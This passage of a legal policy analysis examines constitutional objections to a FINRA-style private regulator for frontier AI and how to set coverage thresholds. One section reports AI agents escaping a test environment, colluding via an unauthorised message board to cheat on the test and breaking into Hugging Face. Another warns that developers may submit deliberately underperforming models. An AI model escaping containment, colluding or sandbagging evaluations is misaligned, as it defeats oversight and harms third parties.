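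That outcome is weak support for default approval of an AI body's rules, because the company's estimate is mostly arithmetic. Judges would probably be less willing to accept a safety standard that became binding because officials had missed a deadline. Letting developers enforce the deadline in court would avoid the problem.

### Private nondelegation: enforcing the rules

Courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the racing authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The authority could open investigations, demand records, search stables, impose fines and sue for injunctions without the FTC's approval. The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but it could not stop an investigation and had no part in the authority's lawsuits. If the accused person settled, the FTC might never examine the case.

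The court compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the mayor reviewing the fines. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. The court also cited real cases, including that of a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The authority fined the vet $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban, while conceding that the vet had bought the substance long before it was illegal.

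The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can control enforcement through its power over the rules, for example by adopting a rule that the authority must get the FTC's consent before bringing a case. The Eighth Circuit had agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and it had not issued a new decision by July 2026. By then, the losing states in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case. The racing authority planned to appeal its loss in the Fifth Circuit, which put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

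The Fifth Circuit seems to have the better argument about settlements. An agency does not supervise settlements merely because it could have written a rule requiring its consent to them. But a strict version of the court's view would make it hard for any private inspector to ask for a document.

The Fifth Circuit also said that FINRA is different, because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. That helps a design that gives the supervising agency all three powers, though it may not be enough. FINRA, too, opens investigations and files charges without asking the SEC first, and the SEC's theoretical power to shut FINRA down does little to protect a firm under investigation. A cautious designer would plan for the stricter rule. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could bring a challenge in the Fifth Circuit.

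Under the stricter rule, an official of the supervising agency would have to approve every formal investigation, every charge and every compulsory demand for records. This would be unworkable for FINRA, which conducts thousands of examinations and investigations a year. An AI body would oversee a handful of developers and might bring only a few cases a year, so an official could read each file within days. Frazier's worry about delay therefore applies less to these approvals than to rulemaking.

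Frazier proposes that private bodies do the research, standard-setting, testing and auditing. A federal agency would still make any decision that compels disclosure, imposes a penalty, suspends a model or shuts a developer out of the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. He would also replace the single SRO with several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under the agency that already has expertise in its subject.

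The plan's constitutionality depends mostly on separating the testing of models from the decision to release them. Splitting the body by subject may produce better tests, but a small private regulator that blocked a release on its own authority would have the same legal defect as a large one.

### Penalties before the agency has reviewed them

The leading FINRA case concerns Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused the firm of breaking that order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In April 2023, FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Alpine went to court, arguing that FINRA was either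 a private company with too much government power or a government agency with improperly appointed officers.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges treated immediate expulsion differently from other penalties because it forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later win at the SEC cannot undo. In this preliminary ruling, the court found only that Alpine would probably win on this point, and it let the rest of the proceeding go ahead.

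According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA's general approach to enforcement violated the doctrine. The majority noted twice that FINRA was enforcing its own rules against Alpine, not federal law. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reads this as a hint that a case about federal law might come out differently.

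The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The Justice Department had urged the Court not to take the case, calling it an "especially poor vehicle for review", but did not defend FINRA's structure, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). On the day the Court turned down the appeal, FINRA filed its proposal to delay most contested expulsions until the SEC has reviewed them.

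The rest of the case went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed it on 23 April 2026. Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, holding that FINRA is a private entity and "is subordinate to the SEC". She had no jurisdiction over the eighth, about jury trials, which Alpine would have to take directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned to appeal. Because Howell is a trial judge, her ruling does not bind other courts.

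Frank Black's dispute with FINRA shows that when review comes only after the fact, a sanction can stay in force for years before it is overturned. FINRA's appeal council upheld a lifetime bar against Black, who appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC did not set the bar aside until December 2023, and he remained barred throughout. Black's separate constitutional lawsuit then failed because of timing. In *Black v. SEC* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina admitted that the court had jurisdiction "just a couple weeks ago" but had lost it because the SEC had finished with the case.

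For an AI developer, failing a pre-release test might be more like Alpine's expulsion than like a fine, because a frontier model kept off the market for a year may never earn back its cost, whatever a court later decides. If so, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would require the supervising agency to review the result before the private body's rejection took legal effect.

That seems to leave a gap in which a developer could release a dangerous model while officials were still reading the test report. Congress could close the gap by writing a waiting period into the statute. Companies planning a large merger must already notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Under a similar rule for frontier models, Congress would impose the delay, the private body would run tests during it, and a federal official would decide whether to extend it. The statute should also name one court to hear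 every challenge, as Frazier suggests for exclusion decisions, so that no developer spends years finding out which court can hear its case.

### Appointment and removal

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who may exercise significant federal power. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers, so the SEC's ordinary staff could not appoint them.

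A related rule limits protections against removal from office. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned the board that inspects auditors. The SEC appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue.

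The Supreme Court made the rule much stronger on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners without giving the cause that the statute required. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may remove such officials at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies. It held that an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The majority declined to define the outer limits of that power and left open whether some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch might be exempt.

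All of these cases involved bodies that the parties or the Court treated as part of the government. The usual test for whether a corporation is part of the government comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a case about Amtrak. A corporation qualifies if the government created it by special law, for government purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied this test to the racing authority and concluded that it was private, so the Appointments Clause did not apply to its directors. In *Kim*, an earlier FINRA case, a Washington judge gave similar reasons for treating FINRA as private: public officials do not appoint its board, it funds itself and no agency compels it to act, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*.

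The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm, wants the D.C. Circuit to reject this approach. On 22 July 2026, the foundation filed a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, in which a man FINRA disciplined is challenging the SEC's decision to uphold the penalty. In *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*, Andrews and Morgan (2026) focus on what FINRA does rather than how it is incorporated. FINRA investigates, prosecutes and judges violations of federal law, and it can end a broker's career. They argue that this is executive power, which only properly appointed officers may exercise. They quote Judge Walker's remark that FINRA's hearing officers are "near carbon copies" of the judges in *Lucia*.

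In their most effective passage, Andrews and Morgan imagine that Congress abolishes the FTC and gives its work to a "Federal Trade Corporation", a non-profit company whose licence every business needs. No president can dismiss its governors, and the accused have fewer rights than they had under the FTC. Andrews and Morgan ask what would prevent this if FINRA is lawful. In August the Washington Legal Foundation applied the same argument to AI and concluded that there can be no FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

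PIABA (2023), a bar association of lawyers who represent investors, gave the opposing view in a brief in the Alpine case. It argued that FINRA's hearing officers and board members are not officers in the constitutional sense because they have no significant independent decision-making power. It also warned that a ruling against FINRA would halt enforcement until Congress amended the Exchange Act.

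The practical warning may well influence judges when they consider FINRA, but it would not help an AI body, since Congress has yet to write the statute and could get the appointments right from the start. History would not help an AI body either. FINRA's defenders can point to brokers who regulated one another from 1792 onwards, and the *Slaughter* majority left some room for functions with a long history outside the executive branch, but there is no comparable tradition of privately licensing AI models.

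As the law stands, the foundation's conclusion is too strong. No court has held that FINRA is a government agency, and the two recent rulings directly on point, Howell's and the Fifth Circuit's, reached the opposite conclusion. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is awkward for defenders of an SRO. The court rejected the appointments claim because the racing authority was private, then struck down the authority's enforcement powers for the same reason.

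The safest response is to let the Commerce Secretary appoint and dismiss whoever hears contested cases. As the head of a department, the Secretary can appoint lesser officers if Congress agrees. An under secretary, such as the one who would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, probably could not. Congress should not let the Secretary appoint most of the directors, because under *Lebron* that could make the whole body part of the government.

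### Whether a board can be beyond the president's reach

Thomas sees the private board as the main way to protect AI regulation from politics after *Slaughter*. The president can dismiss the head of any supervising agency, but the SRO's board is "beyond presidential removal power". In his design, only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

Current case law mostly supports him on the narrow point. If the board is private under *Lebron*, its members are not officers and *Slaughter* does not apply to them. His proposed board is somewhat closer to being a government body than FINRA is, because Congress might name the first independent directors in the statute and the supervising agency could veto later ones. But neither feature gives the government a permanent right to choose a majority of the directors.

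Thomas's removal rule weakens his answer to the nondelegation objection. The Fifth Circuit cited the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as one reason FINRA is under better control than the racing authority. Thomas would give the AI supervisor less power over directors than the SEC has now. A judge who wanted to strike down the AI body's enforcement powers could point to this as evidence that no public official was in charge.

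Protecting directors from dismissal would also give the board less independence than it seems to. A president who disliked a safety standard could not dismiss the directors who wrote it, but could tell the Commerce Secretary to reject or rewrite it. Thomas's limits on such edits would slow a president down but would not stop a determined one. The board could still refuse to fire an evaluator for an unwelcome result, and it could publish the result over an official's objection if the statute allowed it. That independence is useful, and it is easier to defend because publishing a test result doesn't coerce anyone.

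Congress could copy the SEC's existing power to remove directors for serious misconduct, and leave the power to block models with officials whom the president can dismiss. It should also add a fallback clause: if a court held that the directors were officers of the United States, the Secretary would appoint and remove them, and existing standards would stay in force. The Supreme Court preserved the board that oversees auditors in 2010 by striking a few words from the statute, but a company that lost a year's sales because of a regulator's decision may persuade a court to cancel that decision as well.

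Congress could make the AI body part of the government, with directors whom Commerce appoints and can dismiss at will. That would largely resolve the nondelegation and appointments objections, but the body would lose the independence that Thomas most wants from an SRO.

### Competitors who regulate one another

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which includes a decision-maker with no financial stake in the outcome. *Carter Coal* rested partly on this idea, and courts developed it in a long dispute over Amtrak. Freight railways own most of the track that Amtrak's trains use. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together. Under those standards, a freight railway that delayed passenger trains could face penalties. If Amtrak and the agency could not agree on the standards, either could ask for an arbitrator to settle the dispute.

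The D.C. Circuit first struck the law down in 2013 because it treated Amtrak as private. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose and sent the case back. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck the law down again, this time because due process does not allow a company seeking its own profit to regulate its competitors, even if it belongs to the government. In 2018 the same court fixed this problem by removing the arbitrator, so that Amtrak could no longer get any standard adopted without the railroad agency's consent. It let the rest of the law stand.

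A developer whose model failed vetting could make a good due process case if its competitors sat on the board. Suppose that Google and Anthropic had seats on the board that kept OpenAI's new model off the market, in a month when both were launching their own. A court would not need proof that their representatives acted in bad faith. The regulator's defenders could best rely on the agency's consent, as in the Amtrak case, and on a board where industry holds a minority of seats. The racing authority has five independent directors out of nine and strict conflict-of-interest rules, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the due process claim against it.

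Developers could therefore help write standards that apply to all of them, subject to agency approval. They should not take part in decisions about a competitor's model or see its test results. That rules out hearing panels like FINRA's, which include industry members.

Some critics also object that FINRA pays both the prosecutors and the judges in its cases. Howell rejected that claim in *Alpine*, but Boustead Securities and others raised it again in a lawsuit filed in Delaware on 1 April 2026. They also allege that the accusation alone harmed them. According to Quinn Emanuel, the plaintiffs allege that FINRA, before filing charges, told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share offerings that Boustead was underwriting, and that another firm in the case lost its clearing firm soon afterwards. An AI developer could suffer similar harm if news leaked that its model had failed a biology test.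 The body should keep a preliminary result confidential until the developer has answered it and an official has reviewed it, except where users need an urgent warning.

### Jury trials

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had used one of its own judges to impose a $300,000 penalty for fraud. The Supreme Court held that the amendment entitled the accused to a jury in federal court, because the charge resembled an old common-law claim and the penalty was meant to punish. Congress can still send some disputes about "public rights" to an agency. In 1977 the Court allowed this for fines under workplace safety law, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision.

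In *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, Ryan (2026) extends the objection to FINRA, the auditors' board and the racing authority, and describes the loss of jury rights as systemic. At least one appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, was sympathetic in *Smith v. SEC*, decided on 27 March 2026. FINRA had barred a man for life and ordered him to repay more than $130,000 to investors. He lost because he had raised the jury argument too late, but the majority suggested that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury, since the charges resembled fraud and he had never agreed to FINRA's jurisdiction.

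FINRA has not changed its approach. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a hearing officer denied a broker's jury demand and constitutional motion to dismiss. The broker had filed the motion in April, weeks after a February deadline for such motions.

In *Smith*, Judge Eric Murphy raised the deeper problem of whether the government can make people give up a jury in order to work, but he left the question open. FINRA's supporters say that brokers accept its procedures when they join. That argument made sense when joining was voluntary, but Congress has required it since 1983. The Washington Examiner article in favour of an AI body calls compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge" for the same reason. Unlike a voluntary body, a compulsory one could not rely on consent and would have to justify each of its powers.

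How *Jarkesy* applies to AI would depend on the charge. A duty to run a hacking test before release has no common-law equivalent and looks like a workplace safety rule, so an agency could perhaps impose a fine without a jury trial. A charge that a developer lied about the result looks like fraud. A charge that it failed to take reasonable care, as under the duty some senators wanted to create, looks like negligence, which juries have decided for centuries.

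The simplest design would give the private body no power to impose fines. The supervising agency could instead ask a federal court for them, with a jury if the developer wanted one. An AI body would lose less by this than it might seem. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines, so FINRA relies on the threat of exclusion to get them paid, and that threat would be hard to use against a leading developer. Decisions about whether a model may go on sale could stay outside the jury system, since they work more like a licence than a punishment and, unlike fines, need to be quick.

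### Approval before release as a prior restraint

Under the First Amendment, courts are most skeptical of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before anyone has heard it. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring approval before release could be a prior restraint.

Courts have sometimes protected software as speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final decision. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

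A developer would argue that a language model produces words, that people use it to write and learn, and that failing a model for explaining how to grow a virus penalizes the content of its answers. An open-weight developer could add that posting a file for anyone to download is publishing in the ordinary sense. The government would reply that it is regulating a product with dangerous abilities, as it does with aircraft. Hardly anyone reads a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, the way programmers read source code.

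The government's reply to a First Amendment objection is stronger for hacking than for biology, because breaking into a computer is conduct, while giving a user laboratory instructions is, at least on the surface, speech. No appeals court has settled how the First Amendment applies to a frontier model's weights or answers, so it is too early to predict the outcome with confidence.

The outcome would depend largely on which standard a court applied. A rule aimed at content must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few rules survive that test. A rule aimed at function must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this easier standard in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and it gave considerable weight to the government's national security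 judgment. A narrow test for dangerous abilities would have a fair chance under that standard, but a test for political bias or offensive answers would not, and including one could endanger the rest of the system.

The procedure for granting approval also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that film censors must decide quickly, go to court if they want to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof there. In 2002 it held that permit rules unrelated to content, such as Chicago's rules for events in its parks, do not need all of these safeguards, but officials still need clear written standards and applicants must be able to go to court. The one-by-one approval of GPT-5.6 customers, with no published standard, would have been hard to defend under either ruling.

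An AI statute could avoid the argument over which case applies by meeting the *Freedman* conditions. The review would end after a fixed period, such as the 30 days Hassabis proposed, and the developer could then release the model if the government had not acted. To block it for longer, an official would have to issue written reasons and promptly defend them in court. The House's FRONTIER Act falls short of these conditions because its provisional orders are not subject to ordinary court review for up to 45 days. Anthropic's leaked draft, which critics attacked for making officials go to a judge first, is easier to reconcile with *Freedman*. A compromise would let an official block a model at once in an emergency and require the government to file in court within a few days.

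### Objections, present law and design responses

| Objection | Present state of the law | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| A private body writes binding rules | Allowed if an agency can approve, reject and rewrite them | Give the supervising agency all three powers, with no approval by default |
| A private body investigates and charges companies | The Fifth Circuit says no and the Sixth says yes, both in the racing cases | An official signs off on each formal investigation, demand for records and charge |
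| A penalty takes effect before the agency reviews it | Probably unlawful for expulsion, according to the D.C. Circuit in *Alpine* | Congress sets a waiting period, and an official decides whether to extend it |
| Nobody properly appointed the decision-makers | Courts have treated FINRA and the racing authority as private; the *Kielczewski* challenge asks the D.C. Circuit to disagree | The Commerce Secretary appoints and can dismiss those who hear contested cases |
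| The president cannot remove the board | *Slaughter* covers government officers; no court has extended it to a private board | Let the agency remove directors for misconduct, keep coercive decisions with officials, and add a fallback clause |
| Competitors regulate one another | Unlawful if they can act without a neutral agency's consent, as in the Amtrak case | An independent majority, agency consent, and no role for rivals in individual cases |
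| The accused gets no jury | Required for SEC fraud penalties since *Jarkesy*; unsettled for FINRA and for new safety duties | The agency seeks fines in federal court, and the private body imposes none |
| Required approval restrains speech | Unsettled for AI models | Narrow tests of dangerous abilities, published standards, a short deadline and prompt court review |

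## Which developers and models would be covered

Every proposal for an AI regulator exempts most AI companies. Drafters have chosen which ones to cover by the amount of computing that went into a model, the model's test scores, or the size of the company. All of these are proxies for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

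### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high, 10²⁵. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that only a handful of models on the market had reached by July 2026. Google accepts the same figure as an "initial criterion", although it considers a threshold based on compute alone both too broad and too narrow.

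The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can use it to find out who is about to build a large model. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists. Test scores can't provide this warning because they require a model to test.

But training compute measures effort rather than capability, and a developer can get a very capable model with less of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can retrain a smaller existing model for a particular purpose, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model it already has, or let a finished model use far more compute on each answer. The fourth is especially awkward for a regulator because no existing regime bases any duty on the compute a model uses after training.

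A fixed computing threshold will also eventually cover too many companies. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a company whose largest model now falls 60 times short of the threshold would cross it in three years by keeping pace. Regulators also have to rely on developers' own figures, because the United States, the EU and Britain have no independent technical means of checking them.

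### Benchmark scores

Hassabis proposes that the new body choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and treat any model that scores high enough as "Frontier-class". Models from start-ups and universities that scored lower would be exempt. Google also wants a capability standard to replace the compute threshold promptly. Its standard would cover models that can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

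This comes much closer to measuring danger, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Developers also have a reason to want a low score. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation. Hassabis wants the body to write private tests so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. That prevents inflated scores, but it does much less to stop a developer from submitting a version that performs below the model's real ability.

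Hassabis would also update the thresholds to keep pace with the best models. If the thresholds rose whenever the best models improved, a model that could break into a hospital's network in 2026 might no longer count as frontier-class in 2028, even if the hospital's defences had not improved. The threshold for a safety duty should depend on what a model could do to its likely targets and rise only when those targets become harder to attack.

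In August, leading companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that grew out of the June executive order. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk". The government has good reason to keep hacking tests secret, but a start-up still needs to know roughly what abilities would bring it under the rules.

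### Company size

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Financial figures are fairly easy to check, and combining them with a compute threshold spares universities and most start-ups. The right thresholds are far from obvious, though. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, gave about $100 million as an example of an annual revenue threshold.

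A revenue threshold alone would miss a well-funded developer with no product to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the House bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The June draft of the Great American AI Act contained the loophole. The later FRONTIER Act closed it by requiring any developer to publish information and report incidents from the day it passes the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. Heavier duties depend on revenue or spending, and only about five companies would reach the top tier, where they must hire an outside verifier.

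Company size is better used to decide which requirements apply to a developer than to decide whether it is covered at all. A small developer may not be able to afford an assessment every six months, but it can still tell the government if its model has escaped.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that Northgate is a large laboratory. It trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $8 billion a year.

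Pipit is a start-up with 20 employees and $3 million in revenue. Its model took only 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The model is poor at most things, but it gives expert help with altering viruses.

Calder is a security firm with $40 million in revenue. It downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then used 10²⁴ more to make it better at finding software flaws. The retraining also removed most of the model's safeguards.

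| Test | Northgate | Pipit | Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Caught | Missed, at a fiftieth of the line | Caught only if the original training counts |
| General benchmarks | Caught | Missed | Probably caught, if someone tests the model |
| A separate benchmark for each danger | Caught | Caught, if someone tests the model | Caught, if someone tests the model |
| Anthropic's combined test | Caught | Missed on compute and on money | Missed on money |

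Whether a compute threshold would cover Calder depends on how the rule treats the original model's training. California's law on frontier developers adds the original training to the later work, which would put Calder over 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission's guidelines generally make a company responsible for a model it has modified only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing, and Calder's used half of one per cent. Removing safeguards takes little computing, so the European approach would not cover the change that made Calder's model more dangerous.

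Pipit is the harder case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) leaves narrow but dangerous systems outside its general definition, but suggests that a regulator could cover a system that crosses any one of several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks. Pipit would still be difficult to find. Requiring every biology start-up to take a virus test would burden many harmless companies to find one dangerous one.

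Thomas would let the supervising agency designate companies case by case, but mainly to deal with entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules", and Pipit is not evading any rules. The agency should be able to designate any developer when it has good evidence that a model is dangerous, whether that evidence comes from a customer, a researcher or an intelligence agency. The developer should be able to challenge the decision in court.

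### Who should draw the line

Hassabis would let the new body set the thresholds, and Google would let either the body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the capability standard. Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold, with the body as an adviser. Thomas is right, because the threshold determines who pays for compliance and who gets a vote. If Northgate and its competitors controlled it, they could lower it just as a promising start-up was about to compete with them. They could also keep it high enough to leave out a company they supplied or had invested in. Control by members would also invite the due process objection to competitors regulating one another.

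Congress could retain final approval over which models are covered. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a definition to replace the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. This would protect developers from an official who wanted to extend coverage too far, but Congress rarely legislates as fast as developers release models, so the definition could become outdated.

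The FRONTIER Act lets its new Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them makes sense as ordinary models grow. But Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and an Under Secretary who could only raise the thresholds would then be unable to lower them to cover such models.

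A sensible statute would use compute to decide who must notify the agency and capability to decide who must undergo full vetting. The agency would review both thresholds every year, as Anthropic suggests for its own criteria, and could raise or lower them if it published its reasons.

### Training, internal use or release

Hassabis counts his 30-day review back from a model's release. A developer that never released a model would never have to submit it.

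In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the independent evaluator METR, working partly at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The main model involved was internal, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

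A week after disclosing its part in the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said the internal model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". A pre-release review would therefore not have covered it. European law may have the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only once a company puts a model on the market.

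Even a rule that applied from the start of internal use might have come too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already found ways to message one another and reach the internet during training runs in May and June. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

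A regulator would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. The METR investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and outside inspectors might have misread the early signs just as OpenAI's staff did. The agents were also taking a test of dangerous abilities, which is what a regulator would ask developers to run. A statute that required such tests without requiring secure conditions for them could cause more such incidents.

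A rule that covered only released models would also reward secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to influence that debate. But *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

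A company could also earn money from a model without releasing it, for example by selling drug designs or software the model produced. A statute that defined release as giving customers access to the model would not cover this business.

The duty should therefore begin during training, but it should vary by stage. Anthropic says it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it never means to release, and fully vetting each one would overwhelm any regulator. During training, the rules should apply to the developer's premises and practices. The developer would notify the agency before any run it expected to cross the compute threshold, contain and monitor its models, and report any escape.

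Full vetting should come before employees or automated agents start using a model for ordinary work, such as writing the company's code. The review before release could then be shorter and focus on what had changed, particularly the safeguards and who would have access. Thomas would also require models meant only for internal use to pass safety tests. Anthropic's framework is less strict and would require developers to cover an internal model in their published risk reports if it was substantially riskier than the models they sell.

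Vetting before internal use would slow research, because developers now use their best models to build the next ones. The companies may have already accepted some of this slowdown. The August framework would reportedly require them to limit their own employees' access to a model for up to 30 days while the government reviewed it. A rule on internal use would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule on release, because a company that keeps a model to itself is not publishing anything.

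### Foreign and open-weight models

An American regulator cannot inspect a training run in Beijing, so Thomas would put duties on the companies that bring foreign models to American customers. For closed models, the statute would bar cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers from offering access until the SRO had certified the US version. California's SB 1047 offers some precedent for regulating companies other than the developer. The bill never became law, but it would have put obligations on companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

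The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed its publicly funded tests. A company could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for a new test.

Calder could not truthfully sign that declaration. Its work may still be valuable, since banks want to find flaws in their software before criminals do. The plan needs a way for such a firm to submit its altered model as a new one, and perhaps to sell it only to approved customers.

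Thomas admits that no scheme can fully control foreign software, but argues that his would reach most business use, which makes up most of the volume and "much of the risk". The claim about volume is plausible, but the claim about risk is doubtful for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can download an open-weight model and run it on private or foreign computers without signing anything. The registry would do more to keep hospitals and banks from using unsafe models than to keep attackers from using them.

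It is also unclear whether a site that only offers model files for download would count as a deployer. If so, the rule would cover Hugging Face and a large part of the world's open-weight models, but would also come much closer to restricting publication. If not, anyone in the United States could still download an unregistered model.

Google hopes for agreements under which partner countries would automatically accept the American body's verification of a model, and the United States would accept theirs. Thomas regards this as the lasting solution, with each country testing its own companies' models. Aviation regulators already rely on one another's certificates in a similar way. Such agreements would spare a French developer a second round of tests. They are much less promising for China, whose open-weight models worry Washington most, because the United States would have to trust a Chinese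 government office to report that a Chinese model was dangerous.

Smaller and open-source developers fear that this will favour the large American laboratories. According to Nolan, officials appear to have left open-weight models out of the August framework, and people in the industry disagree about who benefits. The exemption reduces the regulatory burden on companies that are trying to catch up, but it may also push customers towards closed models whose developers can call them "government-approved".

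Open models can also help defenders. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the July attack when OpenAI's team contacted it. A slow registry could deprive defenders of such tools while attackers kept using them. But OpenAI expects open-source models to match its own models in ability soon. It has a commercial interest in that prediction, but if it is right, exempting open-weight models would leave some of the most dangerous models uncovered.

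Thomas partly answers the objection about favouritism by leaving open-weight models to the supervising agency. But he would still have the SRO certify closed foreign models, so a body whose American members compete with a French or Chinese company would decide whether that company could sell in the United States. The supervising agency should make that decision as well, using the same standards and deadlines it applies to Northgate.

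## Who would govern the body and who would pay

A FINRA-style body would get its money and much of its expertise from the companies it regulated. It could still serve the public, depending on who sat on its board and how badly a company could hurt it by withholding money or staff. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, handled its dependence on the industry so poorly that the SEC had to intervene in 1996.

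### How dealers captured the NASD

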